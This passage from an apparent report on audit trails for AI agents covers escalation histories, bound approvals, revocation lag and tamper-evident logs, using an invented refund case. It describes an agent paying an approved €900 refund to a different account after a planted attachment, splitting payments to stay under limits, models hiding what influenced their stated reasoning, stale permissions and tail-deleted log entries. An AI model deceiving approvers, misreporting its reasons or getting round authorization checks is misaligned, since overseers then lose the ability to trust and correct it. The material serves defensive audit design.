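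His system can execute, deny or halt. It denies an action when it has the necessary facts and they rule the action out. It halts when a fact is missing or too uncertain, then tries to obtain that fact and starts again. In his worked example, each fact has an uncertainty score, and the limit is 0.2. If the uncertainty score for a risk indicator is 0.1, the payment can proceed. If it is 0.35, the system halts, although nothing has shown that the payment is forbidden. This distinction is useful in a log because it separates two situations that Faramesh's "deny" combines.

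Fernandez also offers a proof that any system that does not recompute authority will eventually act without authority if conditions keep changing. The proof assumes that the authority lapses and that the system acts afterwards, so it shows how the failure happens but not that every such system will fail this way. If a grant expires within seconds, there is much less time for the failure to occur. The paper uses definitions, proofs and worked examples, but no experiments.

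He and Yu focus more on what the system stores. Before a high-stakes action, their system creates a "Justification Proof", which is a structured record rather than a mathematical proof. It contains the proposed action, a snapshot of the relevant context, the policy versions, a risk assessment and the maximum authority that a credential based on it may grant. Several evaluators, which can be programs or people, examine the same record. If they approve, the system issues a temporary credential that grants no more authority than the record allows. An auditor can later reassess the decision from the stored record without reconstructing the agent's reasoning.

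For refund C, a check at 10:07:20 against the snapshot from 10:04 would have found G1 valid and allowed the payment. A check against current information should have found the revocation and refused the payment, so Fernandez is right about how to control an action. But an investigator who recalculates the agent's authority a week later from current information will find G1 revoked for all three refunds, including the two that came before the revocation. The investigator needs a stored copy of the information that the enforcement point had at the time.

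Fernandez's audit layer records the state that the system observed, the facts it needed and how uncertain each one was. The record that He and Yu propose can require another check just before the system acts. In their example, the system may have to check a cloud server's traffic again before shutting the server down. The two proposals are compatible, and a company can reasonably demand both a fresh check and a stored copy of everything the check used.

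Fernandez's exception for busy systems would undermine this. It would let the company keep only a sample of the full records, as long as it logs every halt and every switch between halting and executing. He says the sample must be good enough to reconstruct the agent's authority at any moment, but it is hard to see how a sample could guarantee that. The disputed refunds are all payments that went ahead, and those are the records that sampling would discard. The company should therefore keep the full record of every payment.

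Both approaches also depend on the information being correct. He and Yu assume that nobody has compromised the components that build, approve and store their records. Even without an attacker, "current" information may come from a local copy that is out of date. If the enforcement point last updated its list of grants at 10:06:50, a check at 10:07:20 would wrongly find G1 valid, and the snapshot would record that error. The snapshot therefore needs to include each value's source, when the value was last updated and when the enforcement point read it.

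## Escalations, approvals and stated reasons

The capability-state snapshot for 10:04 lists Lee as a supervisor who may approve refunds of up to €1,000, but it does not record what Lee agreed to. To find that out, an investigator needs the escalation history, which records each step of a request for approval in order, from the event that triggered it to the action that followed.

### What the history contains

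The table shows the history of refund B. The agent's reason, what Lee's screen showed and when Lee opened the request are new to the invented example.

| Element | Refund B | What an investigator can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | €900 is above G1's limit and version 8's threshold | Whether a rule required approval or the agent chose to ask |
| Proposed action and arguments | Refund €900 to the card on file | What the approval covered |
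| Approver's screen | Amount, customer's name, card on file; no attachment | Whether Lee could have noticed a problem |
| Agent's stated rationale | The company charged the customer twice | What the agent told Lee about the reason |
| Approver's identity and limit | Lee, up to €1,000 | Whether the approver had enough authority |
| Decision and reason | Approved; Lee entered no reason | What Lee thought the approval was for |
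| Time taken | Requested 10:04:00, opened 10:05:48, approved 10:06:00 | How long Lee had the request open |
| Resulting action | €900 to the new bank account, 10:06:30 | Whether the company did what Lee approved |

The log needs three entries to show how long Lee spent on the request. With only the first and last, Lee would seem to have spent two minutes on it, when it was open for twelve seconds.

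The history must also include requests that were not approved. Suppose another supervisor had refused refund B and the agent had then asked Lee. Lee's approval would be genuine, but if the history omitted the refusal, an investigator would not know that the agent had asked a second supervisor after being refused, or that Lee may have approved the refund without knowing about the refusal.

If nobody answers a request, the harness may block the action or let it proceed. The log should record the time-out and what the harness then did. Otherwise, a payment that went ahead by default could be mistaken for one that somebody approved.

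A withdrawn request can explain an agent's later actions. For example, an agent might withdraw a request for €900 and then make two payments of €450, each within G1's €500 limit. If the log omits the withdrawn request, the two payments look like ordinary refunds.

If the history links a retry to the refused request, an investigator can see whether the agent corrected the amount or only wrote a more persuasive reason.

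### A click and a bound approval

Zhao and colleagues did not count a click on "approve" in the agent's own chat window as a grant, because a click shows only that a person or program pressed a button. An approval bound to an action's arguments identifies the exact action it authorises and covers no other.

Some products tie an approval to the tool rather than to the literal command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists ChatGPT Actions and a function in the LangChain framework among the examples. For refund B, the record of such an approval might contain only "Lee approved: issue refund", which fits a payment to either destination.

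*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) takes its model from European payment rules, which require the code authorising a remote payment to be tied to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and a change to either invalidates the code. *ZeroGate* (2026) applies the same principle to agents with a pass that covers one exact action and can be used only once. If the destination changes, the agent needs a new approval.

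Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway outside the agent's control that converts the proposed call into a standard description and generates the approval screen from that description. The approver's phone signs a hash of the description, and the gateway executes only the stored description. Anyone with the approver's public key can later check the signature.

Even this signature doesn't prove that the approver read the destination. The phone signs the hash without displaying what it stands for, so an investigator also has to trust the software that drew the approval screen. Most companies have weaker evidence. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten systems for running agents and, by their reading, none produced an approval record that a third party could verify.

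### Refund B, approved and paid

The check that refund B needed is simple. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes software that records the recipient and amount when a person approves a payment, then reads both again from the outgoing request just before it leaves the browser. For refund B, the comparison would be:

| Field | Approval, 10:06:00 | Payment, 10:06:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | €900 | €900 |
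| Destination | Card on file | New bank account |

The two destination fields expose the mismatch. The amounts agree, so a company that compared only amounts would have found nothing wrong.

If Lee's approval covered only a payment to the card, the agent had no authority to issue refund B, because G1's limit was €500 and the agent had no other approval for €900. An investigator can establish this without knowing why the model chose the new account. But if the approval record contained only "€900, approved", the investigator could not tell whether Lee had approved paying €900 to any account or only to the card, and would need a copy of what Lee saw on screen.

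Both fields should contain the actual card or account number, or a fixed code that stands for it. If they contained only "details on file" and someone changed the stored details between the approval and the payment, the two records would have the same wording but refer to different accounts.

### A proof that each approval answers one request

An investigator also has to know which request an approval answered. If the agent had two requests for €900 open at once, "Lee approved €900" could refer to either, and the agent might use one approval for both. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) offers a proof that one design prevents this.

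In Sterling's design, Agentic Redux, agents propose changes to a shared state and a central program checks each proposal against fixed rules. The program approves the proposal, rejects it or escalates it to a person, whom Sterling calls the counselor, and adds exactly one entry to the log each time. Sterling developed the design for medical billing, where a doctor has to make some decisions.

According to the theorem, every decision by the counselor refers to exactly one earlier escalation, and no two decisions refer to the same one. The proof follows the queue of pending requests.

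1. The queue starts empty.
2. The program can escalate a proposal only when the queue is empty, so the queue never holds more than one request. That request has the same identifier as its escalation entry in the log.
3. While a request is pending, the agents can make no new proposals and the program can decide none.
4. The counselor's decision adds an entry with the identifier of the pending request, and empties the queue.
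5. Any later decision must therefore concern a later escalation, which has a different identifier.

The third step is a strong assumption, as Sterling acknowledges. It suits a clinic where everybody waits for the doctor, but a refund company would have to stop all the work that shares the queue until Lee answered. A company that could not stop that work might enforce the same property by making its database reject any decision that does not refer to an open request, and close the request in the same step that accepts the decision.

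The system must also recognise the counselor as authorised, but this is a yes-or-no check that can't include a limit like Lee's €1,000. The proof also assumes that the log starts empty and that identifiers never repeat, although the theorem states neither condition. Sterling writes that a language model generated about 90% of the appendix containing the proofs, and that earlier versions had errors. The argument about the queue is short enough to check by hand, but it would be good for someone else to check the rest.

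The theorem guarantees less than an investigator of refund B would want. Under it, an escalation can remain unanswered forever, and the counselor can approve something other than what the agent proposed. A decision could therefore refer correctly to the 10:04 request and still authorise a payment to the new account. The log would contain both the proposal and the state the counselor approved, but the investigator would have to compare them to find the difference.

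Sterling's log also lacks some of the escalation history. It takes the reason for an escalation from the rule that triggered it and has no field for the agent's own reason. It stores the counselor's reason for a refusal but not for an approval, and it does not store what the counselor saw.

### What a stated reason proves

The agent told Lee that the company had charged the customer twice. An investigator can check that claim against the company's accounts. Even if it is true, the double charge may not be why the model requested the refund. Researchers call stated reasoning "faithful" if it reflects what led the model to its answer.

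A common test of a model's stated reasons is to plant a hint. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added hints such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D" to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model described the hint's influence. Reasoning models, which receive extra training to work through a problem in text before answering, described it much more reliably than the other models.

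The reasons a model states can omit something that influenced its answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that in a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six types of hint, in 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hints least often, at 39.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often, at 89.9%.

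These figures depend partly on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young notes that three methods of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Young's keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working text but only about 28.6% of their final answers. The reason in an escalation request resembles a final answer, since the agent writes it for somebody else to read. Young suggests that the models recognised the hint's influence and suppressed mention of it. The final answers may instead have left it out because they were short, and a keyword search cannot distinguish the two explanations. Either way, if the model's provider makes the working text available, a company should keep it as well as the reason shown to the approver.

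Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used controlled pairs of prompts to look for inconsistent reasoning, such as different arguments for giving two questions the same answer when it can't be correct for both. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews more encouraging research, in which stated reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to solve the problem. It also cites work showing that a model can keep producing reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. Copying an account number into a payment request probably needs little reasoning, so the encouraging finding may not apply to refund B. None of these experiments tested the reasons agents give when they ask for approval.

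Suppose the agent gave a reason for the payment at 10:06:30 and did not mention the attachment. Before reading it, the investigator thought there was an even chance that an instruction in the attachment had influenced the model. If the model acknowledges such influences 40% of the time and never invents one, the probability after reading it is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.375

The missing mention lowers the probability only from 50% to 37.5%. For a model that acknowledges 90% of such influences, it would fall to about 9%. Rates from multiple-choice tests may not carry over to a refund agent, so this calculation shows only how much the result depends on the model. Newer models are not necessarily better in this respect. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that monitorability, roughly how much an observer can learn about a model's behaviour from its reasoning, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra.

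The agent's stated reason can help explain why Lee approved the refund, even if it does not explain the model's choice. If the company stored the request at 10:04, before the decision and the payment, the record is good evidence of what the agent told Lee, and nobody could have written it to fit what happened later. If the accounts showed no double charge, the investigator would know that Lee had approved the refund on false information, whatever had led the model to write it. For this purpose, the company needs to store the exact text Lee saw in a place where the agent cannot edit it.

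### How carefully people approve

An approval proves that someone with authority agreed to an action, but not that they examined it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reviews studies of phone permissions and security warnings, which found that people often pay limited attention to such requests and that repetition can reduce their attention further. People also tend to accept a machine's recommendations without enough checking, which is known as automation bias. *When Agents Act Unwatched* cites research in which people accepted an AI's recommendation when checking it took more effort than relying on it.

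*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured how people respond to an agent's requests. 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action, a second decided only on actions a model had flagged, and a third wrote rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about four kinds of action.

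| Group | Requests beyond the task | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 238 | 96 (40.3%) |
| Decided on flagged actions | 308 | 142 (46.1%) |
| Wrote their own rules | 199 | 133 (66.8%) |

Fatigue from too many requests does not easily explain this pattern, because people in the third group saw fewer requests on average than those in the first (10.9 compared with 18), yet approved a larger share of the requests that went beyond the task. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then usually said yes when asked.

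The comparison is imperfect because people in the third group saw only the requests that their own rules sent to them, and Yan recruited some of them separately to even out the groups. Participants also risked none of their own money. Some of the unrequested actions were harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people in the first group approved. Only seven of them approved a public post saying that the user was travelling.

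Professionals admit to similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident, or a worrying practice, involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%). The answers are self-reported, and the sample does not represent all developers. Only 20% reported logging or auditing their agents' actions, so in many cases there may be no record to check.

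*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, so nobody reviewed the action. In 31, including some of the 80, the request did not give enough information to judge the action's effect. If the log records only "approved", an investigator cannot distinguish these cases from a careful decision. The log should show whether a person made the decision, a standing rule applied, or the software approved everything.

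The approver may also be another language model, in which case the log should include its version and its full input. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models as approvers. The models caught 30% of harmful requests when they saw the agent's description of the call, and 98% when they saw a screen generated from the call itself. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The experiment involved no human approvers, so it doesn't show how much the better screen would have helped Lee.

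In those twelve seconds, Lee might have clicked carelessly or quickly checked a familiar kind of request. Knowing how many requests Lee had handled that morning, and how many Lee had refused, would help show which. But even a careful reader would not have learned from the screen that the money would go to another account, because the screen named the card on file.

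## Reclassification and revocation: who changed the agent's authority, and when

Okafor changed the refund agent's authority twice in five minutes, and each time a refund went out less than a minute later. The first change was a reclassification, which is a change in the risk class of a tool, the sensitivity label of a data item or the autonomy level of an agent. It moved refunds above €200 from a class the agent could pay on its own to one that needed approval. The second change was a revocation, which withdrew G1.

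A log entry that reads only "denied" could mean that a grant was revoked, a grant expired or a check failed. When a grant expires, nobody has to decide anything, because the end date was part of the grant from the start. When a check fails, the enforcement point refuses one request and the agent's authority stays as it was.

### The record of a change

The table shows what the company would need to record for Okafor's two changes. The reasons, the company rule, the token and the later times are new details in the invented example.

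| Field | Policy version 8 | Revocation of G1 |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new value | Refunds above €200: automatic, then approval required | G1: valid, then revoked |
| Authorising identity | Okafor | Okafor |
| Source of the right to make the change | Company rule D-12: refund managers may lower approval thresholds | Okafor issued G1 |
| Reason | Fraud warning from the bank | Second fraud warning |
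| Coverage | Existing and new grants | G1 and everything derived from it |
| Time of decision | 10:02:00 | 10:07:00 |
| Time of effect | 10:02:00 | 10:07:00 |
| Received | Enforcement point, 10:02:50 | Company's message receiver, 10:07:05 |
| Applied by the enforcement point | 10:02:50 | 10:07:30 |
| Sub-agents and tokens affected | None | One access token, valid until 10:15:00; no sub-agents |

A log can easily omit the source of a person's right to change an agent's authority. The capability-state snapshot for 10:04 showed that the company let Okafor pay refunds of up to €2,000, but this permission does not establish a right to rewrite the refund policy. The coverage row also records that version 8 applied to grants Okafor had issued earlier, which the snapshot did not show.

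A log needs to record both when a rule was in force and when each component received it. (Database designers call such records bitemporal.) An investigator uses the first time to decide whether a payment was permitted and the second to decide whether the enforcement point worked properly. If the log has only one timestamp for each change, the investigator has to use the same date for both questions, although it is right for only one of them.

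### Refund A

Version 8 of the policy took effect at 10:02:00, the company paid refund A (€480) at 10:02:40, and the enforcement point received version 8 at 10:02:50. Version 8 was already in effect when the company paid, so the refund needed approval. If the company's record of approvals is complete and contains none for refund A, the payment broke the policy.

The enforcement point made the right decision under the only version it had. The fault was the fifty-second delay in receiving the new version, and whether anyone is to blame for that depends on what delay the company had accepted. Okafor had the right to make the change and made it before the payment. The record establishes that the agent's request exceeded what it could pay alone, but not that the model had received the new rule, which would take a context snapshot to establish.

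These findings depend on how closely the clocks agreed. If the enforcement point's clock and the policy store's clock differed by more than forty seconds, the refund might have preceded the change. Clock error matters less for the ten-second gap before version 8 arrived if the enforcement point wrote both events in its own log, because the order of the entries then shows which came first.

### Refund C

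Okafor revoked G1 at 10:07:00, and the €150 refund went out at 10:07:20 under a token set to expire at 10:15:00. The token's authority came from G1 and ended when G1 was revoked, so the expiry time does not show that the refund was authorized.

The company's message receiver had stored the revocation by 10:07:05, but the enforcement point accepted the token because it was still using its list of grants from 10:06:50. The failure was in getting the revocation from the receiver to the enforcement point. If the enforcement point had applied the revocation at 10:07:05 and still paid the refund, that would be evidence of a fault in its check.

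Okafor acted twenty seconds before the payment. If Okafor's screen reported "revocation complete" at 10:07:05, Okafor had good reason to think the payments had stopped. The record contains no sign that anyone told the agent about the revocation, so the request is not evidence that the agent defied it.

If the payment system had accepted the request at 10:06:55 and held it in a queue, the result could depend on whether the agent needed authority when the system accepted the payment or when the money moved. The company's rule would have to specify which, and the log would have to record both times.

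### When a revocation is complete

The gap between storing a revocation and applying it is the subject of an experiment by Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*. They divide a revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records it.
2. The issuer's system queues a message about it.
3. The recipient acknowledges the message.
4. The recipient verifies and stores the message.
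5. Every enforcement point on a stated list applies the revocation and returns a receipt with the time.
6. No forbidden action takes effect during a stated period of observation.

The revocation of G1 had passed the fourth stage by 10:07:05 and reached the fifth at 10:07:30, but Refund C shows that it failed at the sixth.

The researchers set up eight enforcement points on a network of 16 cloud machines. Two receivers each passed revocations to four of them. The researchers then blocked one receiver's connection to its four enforcement points but left it able to acknowledge and store messages. Of 225 actions attempted after the revocation, 112 took effect. The result was the same in all 30 repetitions and on a second set of machines. Once the connection was restored, none took effect. The 112 were the actions assigned to the four cut-off enforcement points, so the proportion does not estimate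 how often revocations fail in practice.

They also tested a live agent, using GPT-4.1 mini on ten tasks. When the revocation reached the enforcement points, the agent made 31 further calls, all of which failed. When the connection was blocked, it made 344 further calls, 145 of which changed a file or a database. The agent completed its task in only four of 60 runs, so the test is better evidence about what stale permissions allow than about how competent agents behave.

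Liu and colleagues argue that a log ending at the fourth stage can never establish that a revocation worked, because the log would be identical whether or not an enforcement point had missed it. Receipts from every enforcement point are not enough either, since an action may have gone through beforehand. Only one of eight test cases was a completed revocation, but a rule that relied on those receipts wrongly classified five others as complete. Their software also checks for effects, and a late receipt does not clear a violation the software has already recorded. Likewise, the receipt from 10:07:30 does not excuse refund C. However, the verdict covers only the enforcement points on the list, so a company that has forgotten to list one will still get a clean result.

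Delay can be budgeted in advance. *VERA* (2026) suggests allowing for

*v* × (*TTL* + *δ*)

operations under stale authority, where *v* is the rate of operations, *TTL* the lifetime of a token and *δ* the time a revocation takes to spread. For an agent that makes 30 refunds an hour, with 15-minute tokens and a 30-second delay, this gives 0.5 × 15.5 = 7.75, or nearly eight refunds. One-minute tokens would reduce it to less than one. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) would have the audit record state the actual delay, the actions completed before the revocation and the exposure that remains, and would bring in a person if the delay exceeds a declared limit.

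Another way to limit the delay is to make a sub-agent's credential expire unless its parent keeps proving that it is still active. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) credits an earlier design with using this method to limit the "zombie window", the period when a sub-agent keeps working after losing its authority. The sub-agent's own log might then show only that the credential expired, so an investigator would have to look further up the chain for the decision that caused it.

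### Sub-agents, queued work and second grants

Revoking a token may leave much of its authority in effect. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The controller then cancels the task, revokes the token and confirms that the local process has exited. All three steps succeed, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a real transaction.

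The proposed remedy first stops anyone from issuing new authority under the old source. Each provider then installs a barrier at the point where it accepts actions, and accounts for everything it accepted before the barrier. The order of events at each barrier comes from that provider's own log, so its clock doesn't have to be compared with the issuer's. In tests, runs that only cancelled the task, or only stopped new authority, still let a scheduled action through, while runs that also had the barrier rejected it. The test suite was small and used no outside providers.

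Revoking everything downstream would be too crude, because a worker may also hold authority from a second, independent source. Zhu and Wang let such a worker continue, but only after a recorded switch to the other source. By that standard, refund C would be authorised under a second grant only if the system had switched to that grant before the payment. If an investigator finds an unused grant a week later, it shows only that the payment could have been authorised.

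A list of current permissions is not enough to work out what a revocation should stop. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares two histories in which an agent has the same permission today. In one, the permission comes only through a manager, while in the other the organisation has also given it to the agent directly. When the organisation withdraws the manager's authority, the agent should lose the permission in the first case and keep it in the second.

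The number of such histories grows very quickly. Suppose authority passes down a chain from the organisation through *N* agents. Anyone in the chain could also have made a direct grant to someone further down, skipping the agents between. There are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible grants like this. None of them changes who has permission now, but each could matter after a revocation. So 2 to the power *N*(*N* − 1)/2 different histories lead to the same permissions today, which is 8 for three agents and about 35 trillion for ten. A company needs to record who granted what to whom to tell these histories apart, and for ten agents that takes 45 yes-or-no facts.

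The log also needs to record which revocation rule applies. If the company withdrew Okafor's authority and restored it an hour later, G1 might take effect again automatically or Okafor might have to reissue it, depending on the rule. Choi and colleagues analyse both rules, and the same sequence of events can leave the agent with authority under one but not the other.

### Mandato's signed revocations

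*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes an enforcement point between an agent and its tools. It models grants of authority on the mandate in Italian civil law, by which one person acts for another. The person or organisation granting authority signs a mandate that names the grantor, the agent, the permitted tools and their limits, and the period of validity. Each permitted tool also has a class that determines whether a call runs automatically, waits for a person's confirmation or is forbidden. Under this scheme, Okafor's first change would have moved some refunds from running automatically to waiting for confirmation.

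To revoke a mandate, the grantor or a supervisor signs a statement that names it. The system sends the statement to the enforcement points and enters it in the log. An investigator can then check whose key signed the revocation, which an edited database field would not show.

Mandato also blocks actions when its information about revocations is older than a set limit. At 10:07:20 the refund company's list of grants was thirty seconds old, so a twenty-second limit would have stopped refund C and a sixty-second limit would have allowed it. With a short limit, any interruption in updates also stops legitimate payments. Even a short limit can miss a recent revocation, since a list that is ten seconds old may not include one from five seconds ago. The log should therefore distinguish "revoked" from "information too old", and Mandato's records could do this because they include the result of each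 condition the system tested.

The grantor can later approve an action that Mandato denied or escalated, which Racioppi calls ratification. Ratification adds a new signed entry and leaves the old one unchanged, so a reader can see that the action lacked approval at the time and that the grantor approved it afterwards.

Ratification as written would not help with refunds A and C, because it covers only denied and escalated actions, and the enforcement point had allowed both payments. Yet a manager would probably most want to ratify payments that went ahead without authority. Racioppi acknowledges that the legal reading of mandates is not settled doctrine. The system is also still being built, and it has a test plan but no results.

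### Authority lifecycle events

A revocation may be followed by a suspension, a clean-up and a return to work. Sato (2026), in *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems*, defines a series of "authority lifecycle events" for this, each with a reference to the event before it. Like Schrock's, it is one person's draft and has no official standing. These are the main events for a single agent in the version of August 2026:

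| Event | What the entry adds |
|---|---|
| Session revoked | Source and reason; whether the work was finished; whether any action was irreversible |
| Authority suspended | All sessions affected; the operator's authority, if an operator did it |
| Partial state recorded | Last completed action; irreversible actions; possible ways to undo the rest |
| Recovery initiated | Who started it; a block on new mandates for the agent |
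| Partial state disposition | A person's signed decision to undo, complete, abandon or defer the work, with a reason |
| Credential restored | Old and new credentials; how the replacement was made |
| Enforcement component rechecked | An outside verifier's signature; the sessions that ran while its integrity was in doubt |
| Authority restored | Who restored it; whether fully or with limits |

Other events involve groups of agents. For instance, when a sub-agent loses its mandate, the parent agent's record must show whether the parent can continue its own task. A missing link in the series may mean that an entry was lost or suppressed.

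The source field is useful because it distinguishes an operator's decision from an automatic trigger and from a revocation passed down from a parent. But the draft requires a reference to the operator's authority when an operator suspends an agent, and has no such field in the entry for revoking a single session. That entry also records only when the revocation occurred, not when each enforcement point applied it. For refund C, it would record Okafor's revocation but not the thirty seconds that followed. The table has no event for reclassification, so Okafor's first change would need another kind of entry.

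Sato handles changes in the law more fully. If a legislature amends a law behind one of the agent's rules, the entry contains the date of the amendment, the date the company last endorsed the rule and the time the system suspended it. The current draft requires the outcome to go in a new entry that refers to the original, instead of updating the original as an earlier version did, for the same reason that Mandato never edits its log.

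### A change made without the right to make it

Rule D-12 lets Okafor lower an approval threshold. If Okafor had raised it to €1,000 instead, the policy store might have accepted the change, and the enforcement point would then have applied it. An investigator has to trace the authority for the change, just as for a payment. In the model that Choi and colleagues use, a grant or revocation is valid only if the person making it has authority at that moment.

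The record can show that the new threshold was in effect and that Okafor had no right to set it. It can't show whether the payments made under it are valid, which depends on the company's rules and perhaps on the law. The agent and the enforcement point would have had no way to detect that Okafor lacked this right. If the record omitted the source of Okafor's authority, a change like this would look the same as a proper one.

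The enforcement point should probably obey even an unauthorised revocation, because refusing a few good payments is usually safer than making bad ones. But an investigator shouldn't conclude from the revocation that the agent's grant had lawfully ended.

### A downgrade with no person behind it

Some systems reduce an agent's autonomy automatically, as *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes for military agents. Software continually calculates six measures of human control, each between 0 and 1, and takes the lowest as the overall score. Below 0.6 the agents may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 they may take no autonomous action.

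In Sahoo's invented scenario, false sensor data misleads three of eight surveillance drones, and one of them only partly obeys a correction. The score falls to

min(0.91, 0.67, 0.58, 0.71, 0.80, 1.0) = 0.58

and the system restricts all eight. No commander decided this, so the log should not name one as the author of the downgrade. The authorising identity is whoever adopted the rule and its threshold, and the entry should identify the version of the rule that the software ran.

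It should also contain all six measures. The lowest, at 0.58, was for the gap between the drones' assessment and the commander's. The measure for obeying corrections was higher, at 0.67, but an investigator who saw only the overall score could easily mistake the disobedient drone for the cause of the downgrade.

Sahoo warns that an enemy could feed the system false data to force a downgrade, and suggests making this harder by varying the thresholds at random within approved ranges. The log would then have to record the threshold that applied at the time, because the published rule would no longer specify it. The proposal is untested, and its measures would need calibration before anyone relied on them.

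### A later label for an earlier act

Suppose the company reclassifies customers' attachments as untrusted the following week, so that any bank account found in one needs a second check. Refund B would have failed that check, but it did not break the rule because the rule did not exist at 10:06:30. The reclassification may be good evidence that the old arrangement was risky, and somebody may be answerable for leaving it in place, but that concerns the company's policy, not the agent's compliance.

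A reclassification may instead correct an old error. If the company's rules already treated medical notes as sensitive and somebody labelled one "public" by mistake, the note was sensitive all along, and changing its label later does not create a new rule. A payment or email that used the note may have broken the existing rule, even though the wrong label did not cause the enforcement point to block it. The entry for a reclassification should therefore state whether the new value applies from now on or corrects an old error. For a correction, the time of effect is earlier than the time of decision.

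The same two times also reveal backdating. If Okafor had decided on version 8 at 10:05:00 and entered 10:02:00 as its time of effect, refund A would appear to break the policy, but the time of decision would show that nobody could have followed version 8 when the refund was made. Similarly, Sato's draft requires a warning on every session that ran while an enforcement component's integrity was in doubt, but does not automatically invalidate what the agents did.

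## Keeping the record complete and unaltered

An investigator can expose a backdated policy by comparing the time of a decision with its time of effect. The comparison fails if somebody has edited both times or if nobody logged the change. Editing the times damages the log's integrity, which means that entries have stayed as the system wrote them, while omitting the change damages its completeness, which means that the log contains every event it should. Zhao and colleagues point out that financial auditors also test for occurrence, meaning that the recorded events really happened. The standard cryptographic protections preserve integrity very well, but a log with perfect integrity can still be incomplete or false.

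### A chain of four entries

The usual protection is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents from a separate machine, computes

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *i* ‖ *e*ᵢ)

where *e*ᵢ is the content of entry *i*, *H* is a standard hash function, ‖ joins the pieces together and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. The software must always encode the same content as the same bytes, or two identical entries could have different hashes.

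Suppose the refund company chained four entries.

| *i* | Entry | The hash covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:40, refund A, €480 | *h*₀ and entry 1 |
| 2 | 10:06:00, Lee approves refund B | *h*₁ and entry 2 |
| 3 | 10:06:30, refund B, €900 to the new account | *h*₂ and entry 3 |
| 4 | 10:07:20, refund C, €150 | *h*₃ and entry 4 |

If somebody changes the destination in entry 3 to the card on file, an auditor who recomputes *h*₃ gets a different value from the stored one. Replacing *h*₃ as well doesn't hide the change, because *h*₄ was computed from the old *h*₃. Deleting entry 2 leaves a gap in the entry numbers, and *h*₃ no longer matches.

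The chain does not expose the following:

- **An event that nobody wrote down.** If the harness never logged a blocked refund at 10:03, the four entries still form a valid chain.
- **A cut-off tail.** If somebody deletes entry 4, the other three remain valid. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic designs, notes that every beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. Refund C, which the agent had no authority to pay, would be the easiest of the three to remove.
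- **A rewritten chain.** Whoever controls the log can change entry 3 and compute a new *h*₃ and *h*₄.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* reports a test of 2,000 deletions, each removing one entry at a random position from a log. A hash chain alone exposed 88.2% of the deletions, and all the ones it missed were at the end of the log. That miss rate is about what one would expect from logs of eight or nine entries, and it would be lower for a longer log. But the percentage is a poor guide to the risk, because someone hiding a payment wouldn't choose which entry to delete at random.

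### Keys, checkpoints and transparency logs

The logging software can prevent a rewrite by mixing a secret key into each hash, so that nobody without the key can compute a valid one. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of such a chain on ten-entry logs. The chain detected all 500 tampering attempts, including 100 in which the attacker forged the first entry and adjusted the second to match. Every deletion attempt removed a middle entry, so the test did not cover the removal of entries from the end of a log.

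A digital signature uses two keys, a private one for signing and a public one for checking. An outside auditor can therefore verify the entries but not forge them. But the company, which holds the private key, can still rewrite the chain and sign it again. Nian and colleagues grade integrity as level 0 (no protection), 1 (append-only storage), 2 (hash chains) or 3 (signatures). The refund company could reach level 3 and still delete refund C from the end of its log.

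An attacker who takes over the machine can also write false entries with the proper key. Schneier and Kelsey examined this problem in 1998 and 1999, in work that was an early source of the idea of chained logs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) adopts their position that the protection covers entries the machine wrote before the break-in, and that nothing can guarantee later entries are true.

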